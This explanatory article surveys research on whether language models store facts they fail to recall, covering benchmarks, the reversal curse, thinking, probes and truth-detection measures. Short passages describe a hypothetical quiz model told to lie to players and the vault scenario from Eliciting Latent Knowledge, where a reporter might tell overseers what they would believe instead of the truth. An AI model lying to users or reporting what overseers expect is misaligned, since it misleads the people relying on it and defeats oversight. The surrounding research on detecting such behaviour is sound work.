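# Latent knowledge and consistency in language models

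## What it means for a language model to know a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) discusses facts that a language model has stored but cannot always produce. It gives the example of Oasis, the English rock band, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may correctly name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played, but name the wrong band when asked which famous band first played at the Boardwalk, even though one sentence answers both questions.

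Whether a language model knows where Oasis first played depends on what knowing requires. Researchers say a model has latent knowledge when, according to a stated test, it holds a piece of information but does not use it in a given answer. They call a model consistent when its answers to equivalent or logically linked questions agree, even if all of those answers are false. Understanding how a model can hold a fact but fail to give it requires a rough picture of how the model produces answers.

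### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text it receives), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "Oasis played their first gig at the", a model might give "Board" a probability of 0.5 and spread the rest over the beginnings of other names. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the ones before:

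P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If "walk" follows "Board" with probability 0.98, then "Boardwalk" has a probability of 0.49.

The program usually picks the token by sampling, which means drawing at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, it draws in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the imaginary model above names the Boardwalk about half the time. At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token, so a correct answer that is a close second never appears.

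The probabilities come from a long calculation with billions of fixed numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in training by adjusting them over an enormous amount of text until the model predicts the next token well. The model retains information from that text only in its weights, which contain no list of facts that anyone could look up or easily correct. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls the knowledge held in the weights parametric knowledge and contrasts it with knowledge supplied in the prompt. In an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a user begins the prompt with a sentence stating that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final, and the model can then use that fact without retraining.

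A model's memorised knowledge can conflict with its prompt. People usually want the model to follow the prompt, except when someone has planted a falsehood in it, but Augenstein notes that models often ignore information in the prompt. The phrasing of the question can change how much a model relies on its memorised knowledge, and *Memory vs. Context?* found that even unrelated prose in the prompt can have this effect. Testing what the weights hold therefore requires keeping the answer out of the prompt, and even then the surrounding words may affect the model's answer.

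While processing a prompt, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. These change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives two cautions about this method. A powerful enough probe may learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the model, and information that a probe can read may have no effect on what the model writes.

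Developers also fine-tune most models, training them further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights again and turns a program that continues documents into one that responds to requests. Many current models write intermediate text, called thinking, before their final answer. Calderon and colleagues count as thinking both the steps that a model writes because the prompt asks for them and those that developers have specially trained it to write. Each token of this text becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that thinks has more computation and more words to work with before it answers.

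### Why one answer settles little

Much research has treated a single correct answer as enough to show that a model knows a fact. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The president of the United States in 2024 is __".

A model can fill a gap correctly for the wrong reason. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have retained where the author was born, or it may be responding to a name that sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built test sets that separate exact recall of a fact from such rules of thumb, from guesswork and from ordinary text continuation. They found that processing blocks in the middle of the network matter for exact recall, while blocks in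 its late layers play a critical role in guesses and rules of thumb, so the same answer can depend on different parts of the model.

Wording and format can give an answer away too. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put 2,576 medical exam questions to twelve models, once with four answer options and once without any. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Another model graded the free answers, but poor grading is an unlikely explanation, since an independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts that he or she checked. Blind guessing explains only part of the drop. A model that knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and a score of 82.3% would then put *k* at about 76%, far above 50.9%. The options must have helped in other ways, presumably by letting models recognise an answer that they could not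 produce or rule out the ones that did not fit. (Some of the questions may also have become vaguer once the options were gone, in which case the drop overstates the models' trouble with recall.)

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model shown only the answer options, without the image or the question, scored 51% on MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images. Each question has ten options, so chance would give 10%. A model that can exploit cues in the options may not do so when it can also see the question, as the paper acknowledges, but the model's score alone cannot rule out that it did.

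Wrong answers can make a model seem to know less than it does. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Anyone who saw only the second answer would conclude that the model had never learned one of the most common facts in its training text. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that letting a model think before answering unlocks correct answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise effectively out of reach, even though these questions require no step-by-step reasoning. However, a model that thinks can also arrive at a fact it never stored, by inference or an educated guess, so Calderon and colleagues switch thinking off when they test whether a fact is stored.

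Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model must answer every paraphrase of a question correctly to know a fact, and whether it can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Philosophers have no single answer. Under two of the definitions the paper reviews, a lucky guess is not knowledge, but for different reasons. For Crispin Sartwell, a guess is not even a belief, because a belief has to belong to a system of other beliefs. Under the definition the paper takes from Robert Nozick, a guess lacks justification. When the same researchers surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions.

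It is safer to name the test a model passes than to say that it knows a fact, because naming the test does not require deciding what knowledge is. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context resembling its training text, such as the first half of an encyclopaedia article. It recalls an encoded fact when it produces the fact in answer to a question, as opposed to recognising it among options. The elicitation condition is the set of circumstances in which someone asks for the information, including the wording, format, language and direction of the question. The Oasis model has encoded the fact and recalls it in one elicitation condition but not in another.

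### Competence and performance

The distinction between competence and performance, long used by cognitive scientists, applies here. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is what someone does with it on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965, and van Duijn and colleagues conclude from it that passing a single test does not establish a capacity and failing it does not rule one out. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who has learned the material but fails out of anxiety.

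One version of the distinction between performance and competence applies to language models without assuming a humanlike mind. In this version, performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction to models unevenly, questioning good scores more readily than bad ones. In one of their cases, people had outperformed models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A second case involves an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence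 about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, and who had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. With a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", and with more it preferred "glow sticks", although its weights and the question stayed the same.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for competence in the probabilities that a model assigns to strings of text, and treats its answers to prompts as performance. This works well for grammar, where one can compare the probability of "every child has studied" with that of "every child have studied" without asking the model which is better English. Facts are harder, because the probability of "Oasis" as the next token depends on the words before it. Reading probabilities directly removes the randomness of sampling and the need to follow instructions,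 but it does not remove this dependence on wording.

The phrase "ideal conditions" is also loose. If it allowed a prompt that all but gave away the answer, any model would count as competent. As a safeguard for skills, Millière and Rathkopf do not count a system as competent at addition if it looks up sums in a giant table of memorised additions, since it cannot do new sums. This test doesn't work for a single fact, such as where Oasis first played, because such a fact has to be memorised. The nearest substitute is range, meaning how many elicitation conditions bring out the fact and what the model can conclude from it.

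### Closure under inference

The most demanding standard for how much a believer should conclude is closure under inference. A set of beliefs is closed under inference if it contains everything that its members entail. Suppose a woman believes that her library is closed on Mondays and that today is Monday, but is walking there anyway. Her beliefs entail that the library is closed today. If they were closed under inference, she would believe that too.

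People do this all the time, often because the two beliefs don't come to mind together. But even a perfectly attentive person would not believe everything their beliefs entail, because any belief entails infinitely many others and working them out takes time. The rules of multiplication entail that 4,817 times 2,963 is 14,272,771, but hardly anyone who accepts those rules believed this before doing the calculation.

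This standard still appears in proposals about models. Fierro and colleagues, formalising Sartwell's view, say that a model fully believes a statement only if it also believes everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. By that standard, neither models nor people believe much. The paper also draws a weaker requirement from the philosopher J. L. Austin, which covers only relevant consequences, and these need only probably hold. If developers edit a model so that it places Messi at a different club, they can fairly expect it to change the league he plays in, but they need not check every other statement that follows. Philosophers have formal closure principles of several strengths, but the informal idea is enough to distinguish a missing fact from a failure to draw an inference.

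### Ignorance, failed recall, failed inference, inconsistency and lying

The simplest reason for a model to get the Oasis question wrong is that it does not know the answer. Either its training text never mentioned the band's first gig or the model retained nothing about it, so it can only guess, however the question is phrased.

In failed recall, a model has encoded a fact but fails to produce it when asked about it. For example, given the opening of an encyclopaedia article about Oasis, a model supplies "the Boardwalk" at the right point, so it has encoded where the band first played. But it names another band when a user asks who first played at the club.

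In a failed inference, a model can recall two or more facts but does not combine them. For example, a model might correctly answer that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, but say "London" when a user asks which city Oasis first played in.

A model is inconsistent when its answers to the same question disagree, which can happen for several reasons. A model that answers Berlin under one wording and Hamburg under another may be failing to recall the fact under the second wording. A model that never learned where Oasis first played might also be inconsistent, if it guesses afresh each time. Another model that never learned this might name the same wrong club every time, and its answers would be consistent.

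A speaker lies when it asserts something it believes is false in order to mislead someone. Suppose a quiz app's operator instructs a model to keep players from winning. The model answers "Oasis" whenever it is asked outside the game, but inside the game it tells a player that "Oasis" is wrong. If a model can lie at all, this is a lie. Honesty is saying what one believes and truthfulness is saying what is true, so the ignorant model that confidently names the wrong club is untruthful but not dishonest. A model with a false belief could even tell the truth while trying to mislead.

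Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, sort factually wrong answers more coarsely, into those where the model lacks the correct answer in its weights and those where it answers wrongly despite having the knowledge. They found errors despite knowledge across the models and datasets they examined. Different models also went wrong on different examples, so nobody can predict the kind of error from the question alone. Failed recall and lying would both count as errors despite knowledge, and the wrong answers may read the same. To tell them apart, a tester has to vary the circumstances. Failed recall should depend on the wording and direction of the question, and lying on whether the model has any reason to mislead.

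## Facts stored but not recalled

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but failed to recall. The difference matters to developers because a larger model or more training text may supply a missing fact, while a stored one may need only better fine-tuning or more time to reason. Calderon and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing 13 models on WikiProfile, a benchmark they created. They concluded that the strongest models store nearly all of the benchmark's facts but often fail to recall them.

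### The WikiProfile benchmark

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links a subject, which the article mentions first, to an object. For example, according to the article on the band Love and Money, three former members of another band, Friends Again, formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Love and Money is the subject and Paterson is the object. The object is the answer to a direct question ("Which bassist helped to form Love and Money?"), and the subject is the answer to a reverse question ("Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again?").

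Each fact has ten questions. Two test encoding by giving the model the article's text, typically about 100 words, up to the point where Paterson's name would appear. One has the model finish the sentence, and the other replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question. Another four questions leave out the article's text. These are a direct and a reverse question, each asked once in wording close to the article's and once in more conversational wording. The last four repeat the previous four with four answer options each.

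A Gemini model from Google wrote the questions, and an automated check using Google Search discarded those with more than one possible answer. The researchers then inspected 237 facts where four strong models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty.

Each model answered every question eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off, which produced about 4.5 million answers. A Gemini model marked them. (When the researchers had GPT-5 mark a sample as well, the two models agreed on 98.2% of the answers.) A question's grade, g(q), is the share of correct answers among those that the marker could call either correct or incorrect:

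g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5, so five correct answers out of eight are enough but four are not. The study's two main definitions build on this:

- A model **encodes** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, with thinking off.
- A model **knows** a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four of the direct and reverse questions without answer options.

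Calderon and colleagues chose a lenient rule for encoding because a single success in a training-like context is evidence that the model has stored the fact. They chose a strict rule for knowledge because someone who knows a fact should be able to answer a reworded or reversed question about it. They say a model recalls a fact only if it both encodes and knows it. A model that correctly answers where Oasis first played but fails the reverse question therefore still counts as failing to recall the fact.

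### Five knowledge profiles

Facts fall into five profiles, based on the two definitions and the effect of thinking. The table illustrates each profile with the fact about Bobby Paterson and gives the percentage of WikiProfile's facts in each profile for three models. Gemini-3-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 were among the strongest models in the study, and Gemma3-27B is a much smaller one from Google.

| Profile | Example | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27B |
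| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding failure | The model cannot name Paterson even with the article's text, and does not pass all four questions with or without thinking | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | The model names Paterson when it has the article's text, but fails at least one of the four questions even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | The model names Paterson when it has the article's text, and passes all four questions without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
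| Recall with thinking | The model names Paterson when it has the article's text, but passes all four questions only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Inference without encoding | The model cannot name Paterson even with the article's text, but passes all four questions with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Inference without encoding is rare. Calderon and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has not stored where Oasis first played, but has stored that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands performed. The model could guess the right answer from these two facts. Some facts may also be assigned to this profile because the encoding questions failed to detect that the model had stored them.

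### What the models encoded and recalled

Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 34%. (The paper's introduction gives 25 to 33%, but its table supports the higher figures, which Calderon and colleagues repeat in a summary from August 2026.) With thinking, both shares fell to between 11 and 12%. Developers probably favour Wikipedia when they choose training text, so models may well have encoded a smaller share of facts from other sources.

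Larger models in the Gemma family encoded far more facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while recall failures (with thinking) rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues infer that scaling up a model increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve its recall. However, a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall, and the larger models directly recalled a much greater share of the facts they had encoded. That share rose from 6% in the smallest Gemma model to 24%, 37% and finally 47% in the largest.

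Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth, as a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Out of 100 rare facts, then, it lacks five or six and fails to recall about 35 more. Most of the rare facts it gets wrong are therefore stored, whereas earlier research had often blamed models' trouble with rare facts on limited storage capacity. But rarity still affects storage. The model is 11 times as likely to lack a rare fact as a popular one, and only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare fact it has encoded.

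### Reverse questions and recognition

Nearly all the models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Researchers call this pattern the reversal curse and still dispute its causes. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. The encoding questions ask for the same answer as the direct ones, so counting only encoded facts could favor direct questions. But reverse questions were still harder when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

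The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Nine of the 13 did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions but failed to recall it in reverse.

This claim goes further than the evidence allows, since the answer options can give the answer away. In the paper's example, the reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the four options is Friends Again, which a careful reader could rule out immediately. The answer to a reverse question is also often the title of the article, so a model might do well by choosing the most prominent name.

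### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

A model counts as encoding a fact if it succeeds in at least one of two attempts, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. This difference alone produces a gap. Suppose all questions are equally hard for a model, so that it passes each one 93% of the time, with or without the article's text, and its failures are independent. It would encode 1 − 0.07² = 99.5% of the facts and know 0.93⁴ = 75% of them. The real figures for Gemini-3-Pro are similar, at 98% and 72%.

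GPT-5's results show how much the strict rule matters. If its failures on direct and reverse questions were independent, it would pass all four questions on 0.829 × 0.74 = 61% of the facts it had encoded. It passed all four on 65%, so the failures overlap only a little more than they would by chance. GPT-5 failed in the direct direction on 17% of encoded facts, in the reverse direction on 26%, and in at least one direction on 35%, so it failed in both on 17 + 26 − 35 = 8%. It could therefore answer both wordings in one direction for most of the facts that count as recall failures without thinking.

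Direct questions give a fairer comparison with encoding than reverse ones, since they ask for the same answer as the encoding questions. One of the encoding questions is the direct question with the article's text in front of it. GPT-5 failed one or both direct wordings on 17% of encoded facts, so its average failure rate on a single direct question was between 9 and 17%. Even that range may overstate the effect of removing the text, because GPT-5 had two chances to show that it had encoded each fact. The cleanest test would compare its results on the same direct question with and without the text.

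Calderon and colleagues ran several robustness checks, but these do not remove the problem. When they raised the pass mark as high as 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures mattered even more. The result therefore does not depend on the 0.5 pass mark, but the check still required one success for encoding and four for knowledge.

They also ran 104 statistical tests, covering all the models with and without thinking, and found no significant effect of wording. But these tests compare overall pass rates. A model could pass 80% of the questions in each wording but fail on different facts, in which case requiring it to pass both wordings would lower its score.

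Faulty questions are a less serious worry. A bad question could make a model get a fact wrong even though it knows it. But when the researchers inspected 50 facts that three of the four strong models had gotten wrong, they found errors in only three.

The study therefore gives good evidence that models can answer one question about a fact and fail another, but much weaker evidence that a quarter or a third of the facts are stored and can't be recalled. For GPT-5, at most about 8% of encoded facts could have been impossible to recall with any of the four questions, even without thinking.

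### Whether the article's text gives the answer away

The test for encoding has its own weakness, because a hundred words about a subject may let a model work out a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model reject facts that were easy to guess. The instructions for this step include an example in which a passage gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz and the question is which country lies on one side of it. This fact is unsuitable because a reader could guess Iran from the language alone.

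Other examples in the instructions are more lenient. One passage describes a stadium in Athens that fell into disuse, was refurbished and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of an unnamed event. The instructions accept "first modern Olympics" as a hard enough answer, but a model that knew where and when those games took place could work it out without storing anything about the stadium. In another example, the answer is "The Roy Williams Rule", the press's name for an American football rule against a certain tackle, but the text before the question says that the tackle is most closely associated with a player called Roy Williams.

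These examples come from the instructions, not the benchmark, so they do not show how many of the benchmark's facts have the same problem. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the text rarely makes the answer obvious. But a stronger model can infer more from the same clues, and the 95% and 98% figures come from much stronger models. Researchers could measure the effect by running the encoding test on articles about events that happened after a model's training ended. The model could not have stored those answers, so any success would have to come from inference or guesswork.

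### Whether thinking retrieves a fact or works it out

Thinking let models specially trained for it recover between 40 and 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know without thinking. GPT-5 recovered 64% and Gemini-3-Pro 58%. These figures don't subtract any facts that models lost by thinking, so they overestimate what models know, though Calderon and colleagues expect the overestimate to be slight.

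Thinking improved recall more where recall was weaker. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, partly because rare facts had more failures to recover. But it recovered a smaller share of the failures on rare facts, about 55% compared with 73% on popular ones. It also raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which almost closed the gap between them.

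Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking might help. It might make the model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a stored answer.

More varied answers cannot be the main explanation for the specially trained models, because thinking made them give the right answer more consistently. (The Gemma models, which thought only because the prompt told them to, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right nearly every time.)

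It is harder to rule out that thinking helps models infer the answers. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that the specially trained models had not encoded, compared with 40 to 65% of those they had encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly retrieves stored answers, but they acknowledge that inference could produce a similar pattern. A model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The weakness in the encoding test adds to the difficulty, because a fact would count as encoded if the model inferred it from clues in the article. The model might then write down the same clues while thinking and infer the answer again, which would look like recalling a stored fact.

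*Thinking to Recall* tested more directly what thinking contributes. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler, template-based ones. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra computation must have made a difference. The repeated sentence contains no written chain of inferences, although the model might still make inferences in its activations. No amount of filler helped as much as real thinking, and beyond a certain length, adding more made the results worse.

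The content of the thinking matters too. The researchers extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list with thinking switched off. The list restored most of the improvement from thinking and helped considerably more than filler of similar length.

In one question, the researchers asked the model for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave the wrong name with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it the first nine kings. The paper presents this as a classic case of related facts helping a model recall another, but retrieving the fact and working it out are parts of the same process here, because the model uses the list to work out which king comes tenth and still has to get Birendra's name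 from its weights. The list probably helps in the same way as an article's text does in the encoding test, by recreating a context in which the name comes next.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that a model's recall can improve without its reasoning looking better. Thinking raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, from 45.2% to 60.1% on a set of trivia questions. They then trained the model further by rewarding it for correct answers, whatever it wrote while thinking, and its score rose to 70.0%. Its thinking became slightly longer but did not look consistently better. In many of the cases where only the newly trained model was right, it stated the answer earlier. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the best thinking for recall is whatever brings out the memory, even if it doesn't make sense as an argument.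 The model may also have become better at guessing. Its scores improved on other sets of questions too, but the gain on the hardest set was only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

A model can also answer wrongly because it relies on false facts it has just written down. *Thinking to Recall* used a model with web search to check the facts that Gemini-2.5-Flash mentioned while thinking. On the hard questions, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all of those facts were true, but only 26.4% were correct when at least one was false. Harder questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The difference was smaller but remained.

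## Correct answers inside a model that it does not state

Calderon and colleagues judged models by the text they wrote, but a correct answer can also be present in a model's output probabilities or its activations. Suppose a model names the wrong club when someone asks where Oasis first played. The correct answer, "the Boardwalk", may have been its second most likely answer. Or the model may have given "the Boardwalk" a negligible probability, while a probe can still use its activations to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have found correct answers in both places. It is less clear how much of this deserves to be called knowledge.

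### Correct answers among the likely tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked at a model's most likely tokens as well as the one it picks. In one example, a model says that the capital of Washington state is Seattle, but also gives a high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. The paper's measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the k most likely tokens:

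Hits@k = questions with the correct answer among the top k tokens / all questions

On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 17.2% at k = 1 and 57.9% at k = 5. At k = 100, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, it scored between 87% and 91%, depending on how popular the subjects were.

These figures probably overstate what the model has stored. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. If the answer is "Manchester", "chest" counts, and so does "Man", even if the model was about to write "Mandela". With a hundred tokens, some will match by chance, and finding out how many would require counting how often they match a wrong answer of the same kind. A model might also rank Olympia highly because it has narrowed the answer down to cities in Washington state, without knowing which one is the capital.

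A second experiment suggests a smaller effect. The prompts allowed models to reply "unsure", and Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens for that reply so that the models had to give a different one. On the most popular DBpedia subjects, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B. Some of the "unsure" replies had therefore displaced a correct answer, though a model that has to guess will sometimes be right by chance. The smaller model's 13.6% is also far below the 90.5% it scored on the same subjects at k = 100.

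Another way to use the probabilities is to restrict what a model can write. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, gave the program a list of names and let it choose only tokens that continued one of them. For a question about what a monument is made of, the list contained every material in a database of facts called YAGO. This raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3% to 46.0%. (The score, F1, combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it gives.)

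Part of the gain comes from giving the answer in the expected wording. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, a model answered "marble" and got no credit, because the expected answer was "Tuckahoe marble". With the list, it gave the full name. In other cases the answer itself changed. For example, a model first said that the television series *Choti Sarrdaarni* was in Punjabi, but correctly said Hindi with the list.

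The list also helps by ruling out wrong answers. When El Hamdani and colleagues used one list of 3.6 million names for all questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored only 35.8%, so about three quarters of its gain depended on a list suited to the question. The test is therefore closer to recognition than to recall. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the general list produced about two thirds of the gain.

### From the vault problem to truth probes

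Much of the interest in looking beyond a model's output goes back to a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the people watching will notice nothing, but the system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

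The problem is how to train a reporter, a component that answers questions using this information. People can train it only on cases where they know the right answer. In those cases, a reporter that passes on the system's information gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Both therefore score equally well in training, although people want only the first.

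Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without right answers altogether. They turned each question into two statements, one that answers it with yes (x⁺) and one that answers it with no (x⁻). They then trained a probe, which gives each statement a probability p of being true, to make this quantity as small as possible:

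[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part of the score is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, but the second part would then be 0.25. A probe scores best when it gives one statement of each pair a probability of 1 and the other 0. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the resulting probes were on average about 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

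### How *Inside-Out* measures hidden knowledge

A probe that is right more often than the model does not yet show that the model knows more than it says, since the comparison depends on how one reads the model's own view from its output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a measure that works the same way for outputs and activations. It starts with a list of possible answers to a question and a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to give each answer a number. The measure, K, is the share of pairs that the method puts in the right order:

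K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

Suppose the question is where Oasis first played. The list has two correct phrasings, "the Boardwalk" and "the Boardwalk club", and three wrong answers, "the Haçienda", "the Cavern Club" and "Wembley Stadium". This makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If a method ranks the answers, from highest to lowest score, as the Boardwalk, the Haçienda, the Cavern Club, the Boardwalk club and Wembley Stadium, then "the Boardwalk" ranks above all three wrong answers and "the Boardwalk club" ranks above one, so K = 4/6 = 0.67. If both phrasings rank above all three wrong answers, K = 6/6 = 1, which the paper calls perfect knowledge.

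K can be the same whether or not the top answer is right. If the Haçienda came first, followed by the two correct phrasings and then the other two wrong answers, K would again be 4/6.

An external scoring method uses only the model's output probabilities. The paper tests three of these:

- the probability that the model writes the answer
- the same probability, adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when a prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks for a verdict

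An internal method can also use the model's activations. The paper's internal method is a probe that estimates, from the activations for a question and a proposed answer, whether the answer is correct. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. The list had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put three pairs in the right order (K = 0.375), ranking them by the model's verdicts put five in the right order (K = 0.625), and ranking them by the probe put all eight in the right order.

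### What *Inside-Out* found

The main experiment used three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answered about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label a musician records for or who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and each question normally has only one correct answer. For every question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and used another model to grade them all.

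The probe gave a higher K than any external method for all three models and all four topics. The average relative gap was 40%, which could mean a K of 0.7 rather than 0.5. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. Asking the model for a verdict was always the best external method. Even without a probe, therefore, asking for a verdict can identify some correct answers that the model is unlikely to write.

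For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all the questions, or about one in six of those the model had failed. The researchers describe these as answers that a model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

Hidden knowledge made much less difference to accuracy than to K. When a model took the most likely token at each step, it answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average. Picking the answer with the highest probe score out of the 1,000 raised this to 23.7%, although 44.3% of the questions had at least one correct answer among them. K rose more because it counts every pair of answers ranked in the right order, including pairs far below the top answer. With the missing correct answers added to the lists, picking by probe score would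 have given 32.0% accuracy.

### What else a probe might track

A probe might have learned the facts from its own training examples. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used different people, products and works in the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on the words of the questions and answers, without the model's activations. These classifiers scored about 50% at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which is no better than chance, while the probe scored 64%.

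A probe may also track something that is only correlated with truth, which is harder to rule out. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on simple true and false statements and then tested them on negated ones. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth, so a probe that tracked truth should have reversed its output, but the probes often didn't.

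The two philosophers also argue that training without labels, as in the method of Burns and colleagues, does not single out truth. Such a probe can pick up any property that one statement in each pair has and the other lacks. Truth is one such property, and being commonly believed is nearly another. The same difficulty arises with the reporter in the vault, because what a person would believe about the diamond matches the truth in every case that people can check.

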